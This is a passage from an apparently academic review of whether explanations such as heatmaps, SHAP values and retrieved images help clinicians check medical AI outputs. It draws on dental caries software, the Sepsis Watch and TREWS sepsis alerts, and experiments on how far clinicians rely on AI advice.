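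Glick and colleagues call their yellow colouring explainable because users see it on the radiograph instead of receiving only a verdict. A reader who accepts this definition, or the "proxy explainability" of Thaweesapphithak and colleagues, could wrongly conclude that explanations raised dentists' sensitivity by more than 30 points in ADEPT.

An explanation of the model would also have to show what influenced its output. For example, the model in *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (2026) looks for changes in the lining of the mouth that can become cancerous, using an ordinary photograph, a fluorescence image, and a questionnaire. For one patient, SHAP values showed that the ordinary photograph had counted against such a change and the fluorescence image for it.

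This tells a dentist something that a mark on the photograph would not. A dentist who learns that the two images conflict might take more photographs before referring the patient, as the researchers suggest. But a few cases that developers select to illustrate a method can't show how often dentists would act on such a conflict, or whether they would be right to.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether an explanation helps with marks like the disputed arrow by using the three-arm design described earlier, which compares no software, marks alone, and the same marks plus an explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such an experiment outside dentistry. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with the AI's suggested dose, and with that dose plus an explanation.

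For caries, the explanation could be a heatmap of each marked surface, made from a crop of the tooth so that the heatmap's cells are small enough to be useful. The researchers should first test on bitewings whether the heatmaps are faithful to the model. Otherwise, a negative result could mean either that dentists can't use heatmaps or that these heatmaps contained no information about the model.

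The experiment also needs a better reference than another panel's opinion of the same image. Devlin and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Mejàre and colleagues, whose patients were due to have premolars extracted for orthodontic reasons. The researchers could therefore compare the radiographs with the teeth themselves, and the radiographs revealed only 36.7% of the enamel lesions. A new study could also use teeth already due for extraction, though most of its patients would be young.

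The most important result would be how often dentists accept false marks. Suppose they accept 60% of them when they see marks alone, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50% with heatmaps. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, the number of decisions needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. With 0.6 and 0.5, this gives about 384 decisions. If each dentist judged 20 false marks, 20 dentists per condition would be enough if every decision were independent. But some dentists accept marks more readily than others, so decisions by the same person tend to be alike. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the researchers would need nearly twice as many decisions, or about 38 dentists per condition. ADEPT had 11 or 12 dentists in each group.

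Twenty false marks per dentist is realistic, since the assisted dentists in ADEPT each left about 35 on their 24 radiographs. The researchers should use errors the software really makes, because a false mark caused by overlapping teeth may produce a different heatmap from a mark the researchers drew themselves. They should also count how many correct marks dentists reject, since a heatmap that makes dentists doubt every mark would reduce false alarms but also lead them to miss lesions.

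Finally, dentists should say how they would treat each surface. Rejecting a false mark matters much more if the dentist would otherwise have drilled than if the patient would have received fluoride. MedPath's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection* describes a Dutch trial in which dentists plan treatment from the same bitewings with and without AI, one month apart. BiotechHunter lists a planned enrolment of 25 and a completion date of June 2026. The trial can show whether AI marks lead to more drilling. To test explanations as well, a similar trial could add a third reading of the same radiographs with marks and heatmaps, and randomise the order of all three readings.

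## Checking AI outputs in clinical use, with and without explanations

Clinicians at work can check an AI's output by opening the patient's record, examining the patient, ordering another test or asking a colleague. Most experiments rule out these checks, but in the hospitals where researchers have observed or interviewed users, clinicians mostly relied on them, whether or not the software explained its output. Some authors argue that a model with well-tested accuracy needs no explanation, while others consider explanations necessary for consent and responsibility. Still others argue that an explanation is useful only if it makes the output easier to check.

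### Sepsis alerts without reasons

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built a deep learning system, Sepsis Watch, that estimates every hour how likely a patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the hospital introduced the system in its emergency department.

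The developers chose not to explain the model's scores. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, and US rules promote the same treatment whatever the cause, so the team saw little use in explaining a high score. It worried more about unnecessary alarms. An earlier alert at the hospital had appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications.

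With Sepsis Watch, a specially trained nurse monitors a tablet that marks patients in red when their score is above 60%. The nurse phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat. Only about one in five patients above the threshold had sepsis by the hospital's criteria, so someone had to separate the real cases from the false alarms.

An anthropologist with independent funding conducted 27 interviews and observed clinical work for more than 30 hours. The nurses had begun opening the patient's electronic record before phoning the physician, which the designers had not planned. One interviewee called this "due diligence", because the physician would ask questions that the nurse could not answer from the score. The physicians never saw the app, so the explanation they received was whatever the nurse had found in the record.

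Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation even if the model's output does not, and that getting from the output to a decision takes considerable work. A list of the measurements behind each score might have saved the nurses some of this work, but they would still have needed the patient's record for anything the model did not use.

The staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a drug label. It listed the model's area under the curve (0.88 on older patient data and 0.94 on more recent data), warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, and stated that the model gave no reasons for high scores. Clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first, but they adjusted over time. The paper does not report how often they were right to accept or dismiss an alert, and most of its authors helped build the system.

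### Sepsis alerts that clinicians could confirm

TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, also warns of sepsis. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used it at a 285-bed hospital in 2018 and 2019. TREWS could show how much each measurement had contributed to an alert, but the clinicians had little time to look at this information.

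Several of the clinicians wrongly assumed that the system checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. It had instead learned combinations of signs from past patients. Still, they did not think that knowing the reasons for a particular alert would change their decision. One physician said it would be "more than enough" to know that this was a machine learning tool.

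Clinicians checked alerts by looking at the patient. The hospital's version of TREWS made this easier because it waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, which gave the physician something to confirm, but waiting also delays the warning. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to act before any symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial results or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who then turned out to have sepsis.

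Their trust in the system came from watching it with different patients, from colleagues' recommendations and from studies of its accuracy. One emergency physician wanted to know "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". Clinicians in surveys also ask for validation on similar patients.

Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, although they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Henry and colleagues report response rates of 6% to 45% for most such systems. The interviews included only people who used TREWS in their daily work, so the sample may underrepresent those who distrusted it. One of the researchers is affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells the technology.

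### Disagreement without reasons

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital that used AI to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. In all three, the AI often contradicted the radiologists' first judgement without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

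Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of questioning each result and relating it to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they did not use the AI's results in their final decisions. The type of output may be part of the reason, since a radiologist can re-examine a marked spot in the lung, but a bone age is a single number for the whole hand.

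Some clinicians use AI mainly to confirm what they already think. In fieldwork for *Redefining intelligence*, a Dutch dermatologist recognised a mole as harmless and then pointed to the algorithm's low risk percentage as confirmation. Such agreement leaves the decision unchanged, so the output can improve a decision only if the clinician is willing to reconsider when it contradicts their judgement.

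*Nothing works without the doctor* reports interviews with physicians who had just tried a decision support system in an experiment. Many had made their own assessment first and then used the system's recommendation to question it. When they could no longer follow the system's reasoning, they often went back to their own judgement. This protects them from some bad advice but also leads them to reject good advice that is hard to understand.

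Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that this problem will grow as algorithms improve, because an algorithm can outperform a physician only by sometimes contradicting the physician, and physicians do not know how to use advice that conflicts with their own view. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinicians considered explanations essential to trust, particularly when they disagreed with the AI. The TREWS users cared less about reasons, perhaps because they could settle most disagreements at the bedside.

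### Why observation cannot isolate an explanation's effect

Field studies show how clinicians use AI under real conditions, but they can't isolate the effect of explanations. TREWS came with training sessions, a development team that answered questions, and alerts that appeared only after symptoms were visible. Any of these could account for its high use. Sepsis Watch gave scores without reasons, and no comparable ward used the same scores with reasons.

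Comparing cases in which clinicians opened an explanation with cases in which they did not would also be misleading, because clinicians may open explanations only for doubtful alerts. Suppose a physician receives 100 alerts, opens the explanation for 20, and dismisses 10 of those 20 (50%) and 8 of the other 80 (10%). The dismissal rate is five times as high for alerts with an opened explanation, but this difference could occur even if the explanations had no effect.

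A hospital could test whether explanations help physicians check alerts by showing them for a random half of the alerts and hiding them for the rest. It would then compare how often physicians accepted real cases and dismissed false alarms in each half. Field studies without random assignment are better evidence of how people check outputs, and of whether they have time to read explanations, than of whether explanations improve their decisions.

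### Validated accuracy in place of explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) compares AI to drugs that work for unknown reasons. Physicians prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before researchers discovered how it works, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so careful tests of whether something works are a better guide than a plausible account of how it works. If hospitals insisted on models they could explain, they might have to accept less accurate ones.

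Sendak and colleagues make a similar comparison with laboratory tests. A physician who orders a blood test usually knows its sensitivity and specificity but not exactly how the laboratory produces the result. Regulation ensures that the test is reliable, and the physician concentrates on using the result well.

Both comparisons set a high standard for validation. Regulators normally require trials of a new drug's effects on patients, whereas developers often test a model only on stored cases. The pneumonia model's accuracy on stored cases did not reveal that it scored asthma as protective, but a trial that measured deaths could have.

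A model may become less accurate when the scanner, patients or treatment habits change, whereas an aspirin tablet has the same contents in every hospital. One validation study of a model is therefore not enough. The Sepsis Watch team continued to monitor its model after launch and displayed the current scores on a screen in its office.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by criticising the explanations themselves. A heatmap shows which regions of an image were important to the model's output, but not which features of those regions mattered. Clinicians have to fill this gap, and if they assume that the model used the features they would have looked for, the heatmap reassures them without good reason. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, and would keep explanations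 mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

Later experiments partly support this criticism. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did little to protect physicians from biased models, and written reasons made medical students more likely to give up a correct diagnosis in another experiment. But marks on head CT scans helped readers accept correct advice, so the criticism does not apply equally to everything developers call an explanation.

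Afroogh and colleagues also prefer verification to explanation. They want qualified experts to test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which offered only shallow explanations. Few offered interactive explanations adapted to the user, the type that contributed most to users' understanding.

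A recent essay in *JAMA* questions whether physicians should check AI outputs at all. According to Medical Economics, it argues that when AI consistently outperforms people working alone, it also outperforms people working with AI, so human oversight could make care worse. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a *JAMA* article with this argument whose authors include a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company. Many of the comparisons behind such claims use simulated examinations or written cases, in which the AI does not have to notice that the record is wrong or that the patient looks ill.

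### Consent and responsibility

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, examine explainability from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives and conclude that leaving it out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine. A physician who does not understand a recommendation cannot properly inform the patient about it, so the patient's consent is incomplete. The physician also remains responsible for the decision and needs some way to judge the recommendation, especially when they disagree with it.

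London's reply can be applied to the argument from consent. Patients validly consent to lithium when they know its likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives, although nobody can tell them exactly how it works. Similarly, a dental patient who knows how often the software's marks are wrong could give informed consent without a heatmap.

Physicians' responsibility for their decisions is a better reason to want an explanation. A physician who disagrees with a high risk score may know only that the model has an area under the curve of 0.88. This figure describes the model's performance over many patients and does not show whether this patient is an exception. If a faithful explanation showed that the score was high mainly because of lactate, a physician who knew the patient had recently had a seizure would have a specific reason to discount the score.

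A clinician can also take responsibility without understanding the model, as the Sepsis Watch users did. They could defend their decisions to a colleague or a court because they based them on findings in the patient's record. This works only if the record contains enough information to decide the case. If the model's advantage comes from patterns that no clinician can see in the record, the clinician must either trust the model's validation or ignore its output.

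### Physicians who could have learned from outcomes

Anyone who relies on a model's validated accuracy also needs a way to notice when the model fails. Physicians might notice failures by watching their patients' outcomes, as the TREWS users believed they had. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

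In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
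|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

On average, the physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. In the first, whom the physicians treated did not depend significantly on their stated attitude to AI in general or on how reliable they said this system was.

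The physicians' own treatment decisions made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, treating 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others would lead to about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. A physician who only counted recoveries would think the labels were right, although the difference came from treating more patients in the first group. To find the error, the physician had to compare how often treated patients recovered in each group.

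In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians judged the drug by that figure and paid little attention to the patients who recovered without it. In the second experiment, they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of these would have recovered anyway, so the results on screen included evidence that the drug did nothing.

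This result casts doubt on the expectation that individual users will discover a model's faults through experience. It is less of a problem for formal validation, because a hospital with as many records as the second experiment produced (7,080 patient outcomes in total) could easily have compared recovery rates by label and treatment. The physicians received no explanation of the labels, so the experiments can't show whether one would have helped. A plausible explanation might have made the labels even more convincing.

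Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels could have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and they probably assumed that someone had already validated the AI. The experiments also didn't include a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human expert, so the results may reflect a tendency to believe any classification rather than a particular trust in AI. In practice, physicians would know the patient's history and could draw on their knowledge of similar drugs.

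### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Explanations rarely make a person working with AI more accurate than either would be alone. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that this is because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that influenced the route-finding program would not let anyone check the route, even if the list were completely faithful.

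A simple calculation shows how an explanation can encourage checking or discourage it. Let *q* be the user's estimate of the probability that the output is right, *h* the cost of accepting a wrong output and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always reveals an error, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × *h* > *c*

Suppose a physician thinks an output is 80% likely to be right, and accepting a wrong one would cause harm equivalent to 20 minutes of work. The expected harm from not checking is then 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes. If a check takes 6 minutes, the physician has reason to skip it. If an explanation points to the relevant laboratory result and shortens the check to 1 minute, checking becomes worthwhile.

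But the same explanation may make the output seem more likely to be right. If the physician's estimate rises from 80% to 96%, the expected loss from not checking falls to 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 minutes, and a one-minute check no longer seems worth the time. Clinicians do not make this calculation explicitly, and the harm to a patient is hard to express in minutes. Still, the calculation shows why a persuasive explanation can lead to fewer checks, even if it makes each check easier.

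This argument fits several of the earlier results. A radiologist can often check a marked bleed on a head CT scan at a glance. When a SHAP list gives lactate 20 points, a physician has no independent way of knowing how many points it should get. A physician can check part of a written rationale, such as a white cell count it cites, but the diagnosis may still be wrong if the rationale omits the findings against it.

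The arrow on the disputed bitewing already shows the dentist where to look, so a heatmap over the same contact would not make the check any easier. The radiograph alone may not be enough to resolve the dispute. Software could help more by displaying an earlier radiograph of the same surface next to the new one, so the dentist could see whether the dark area had grown. The dentist could also separate the teeth slightly with an elastic ring for a few days and then inspect the surface directly.

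Clinicians can't check some outputs at the time they have to act. If a model estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years, no examination today will show whether the estimate is right. In such cases the clinician depends on evidence that similar estimates were right in the past.

### Retrieved images with a known diagnosis

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, designed an aid specifically for checking AI diagnoses. When the AI suggests a diagnosis for a chest X-ray, the software displays four other X-rays with that diagnosis, confirmed by physicians, for the user to compare with the patient's image. The software selects these X-rays by diagnosis, not by what the model responded to, so they do not explain the model.

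The researchers tested the aid with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays: three without AI, three with only the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and a heatmap, and three with the retrieved images. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the X-rays correctly. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
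| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| With heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| With retrieved images | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, physicians scored 5 percentage points higher with retrieved images than with the diagnosis alone. With three X-rays per condition, the confidence intervals around these scores extend about 12 points in each direction, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The aid was designed to help physicians detect errors, but the images made no difference when the AI was wrong.

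Given this AI's accuracy of 67% on its own, physicians would be correct about 55% of the time overall with retrieved images and 52% with the diagnosis alone. Even without the AI's advice, physicians did poorly on the X-rays it got wrong, which suggests that these images were difficult. Wrong advice therefore could not lower their accuracy much, as with the primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment.

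The choice of images may also limit how much the aid helps. All four show the diagnosis that the AI suggested, so a physician sees only images that support it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, similar images also carried the predicted label, and they made lay users less accurate when the prediction was wrong. Showing examples of the two most likely diagnoses side by side would let the user compare them, but neither study tested this.

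### Information about reliability

Software can also help users decide which outputs to check by showing how reliable each one is. A calibrated probability does this for a single output. The software's accuracy on similar past cases would do this for a type of case. Suppose 65% of a caries program's marks are right overall, but only 40% of those on overlapping teeth. A dentist who sees the 40% figure next to such a mark has a specific reason to look for other evidence.

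Gaube and colleagues suggested in 2021 that new users could learn a system's strengths and weaknesses from a set of selected test cases before using it with patients. They left open what this training should look like. Its advantage over learning on the job is that users would see the correct answer to every case immediately, and the cases would not depend on their own treatment decisions.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of these aids, using visual puzzles and logic questions from the American law school admission test. The participants were not clinicians. In both experiments, the AI was right about six of ten items. The table shows how often participants agreed with the AI when it was right and found the correct answer when it was wrong.

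| | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

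On the puzzles, participants given probabilities corrected more errors than those given written explanations, but the differences between the aids were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, participants were clearly most accurate with the AI's written explanations, the only aid that made them more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%.

Fok and Weld's argument may explain this contrast. A reader can check the steps of a verbal argument against the wording of the question more easily than a description of a visual pattern against the pattern itself. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. Medical cases differ from both tasks because the information needed to check an answer is often not on the page.

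In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 27 people solved puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though the gain in accuracy had come from seeing the answer.

Cohen and colleagues also used the participants' existing answers to calculate how accurate the decisions would have been if the software had decided some of the puzzles alone. Their rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was far more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when participants saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. They did not test the rule with new participants. In a hospital, such a rule would also raise the question of who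 is responsible for the cases that no clinician reads.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A clinician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't adopt its answer without noticing. Xu and colleagues tested this order with both of their groups. Half of the participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a second decision. The other half answered with the suggestion visible, then reconsidered their answer after it disappeared from the screen. Both halves received the same information by the end.

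Whether users saw the AI first did not significantly affect their final accuracy. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points among primary care physicians, with a confidence interval from about 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other, and half a point among lay users. Both groups seemed to defer to the AI more when they saw it first, but the lay users' average increase of 8.4 points was not significant after statistical adjustment.

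*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, says that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The preprint's accuracy results support this only weakly, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include both a useful benefit and some harm.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also make people less willing to change it. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This may be one reason the medical professionals in *Calibrating Reliance*, who also answered first, so often ignored the AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, by Liu and colleagues, in which considering the AI's output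 alongside one's own assessment worked better than handing the case from one to the other. That comparison covers more than the order of the two judgements, but it is another reason not to assume that strict separation is best.

Having the clinician judge first does have a practical advantage, because it shows when the clinician and the AI disagree. Xu and colleagues suggest that software could give a short rationale in routine cases and show more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the software's. Like the HIV clinician's habit of opening explanations only after a disagreement, this would save time but miss errors shared by the clinician and the AI.

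With software that lets the user hide its marks, as the system tested by Wu and colleagues did, a dentist can already record a first reading, switch on the marks and record any changes. When a later examination or radiograph settles whether a surface had caries, the practice could count how many of these changes were right. The dentist would not have to judge the software from memory, as the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had to.
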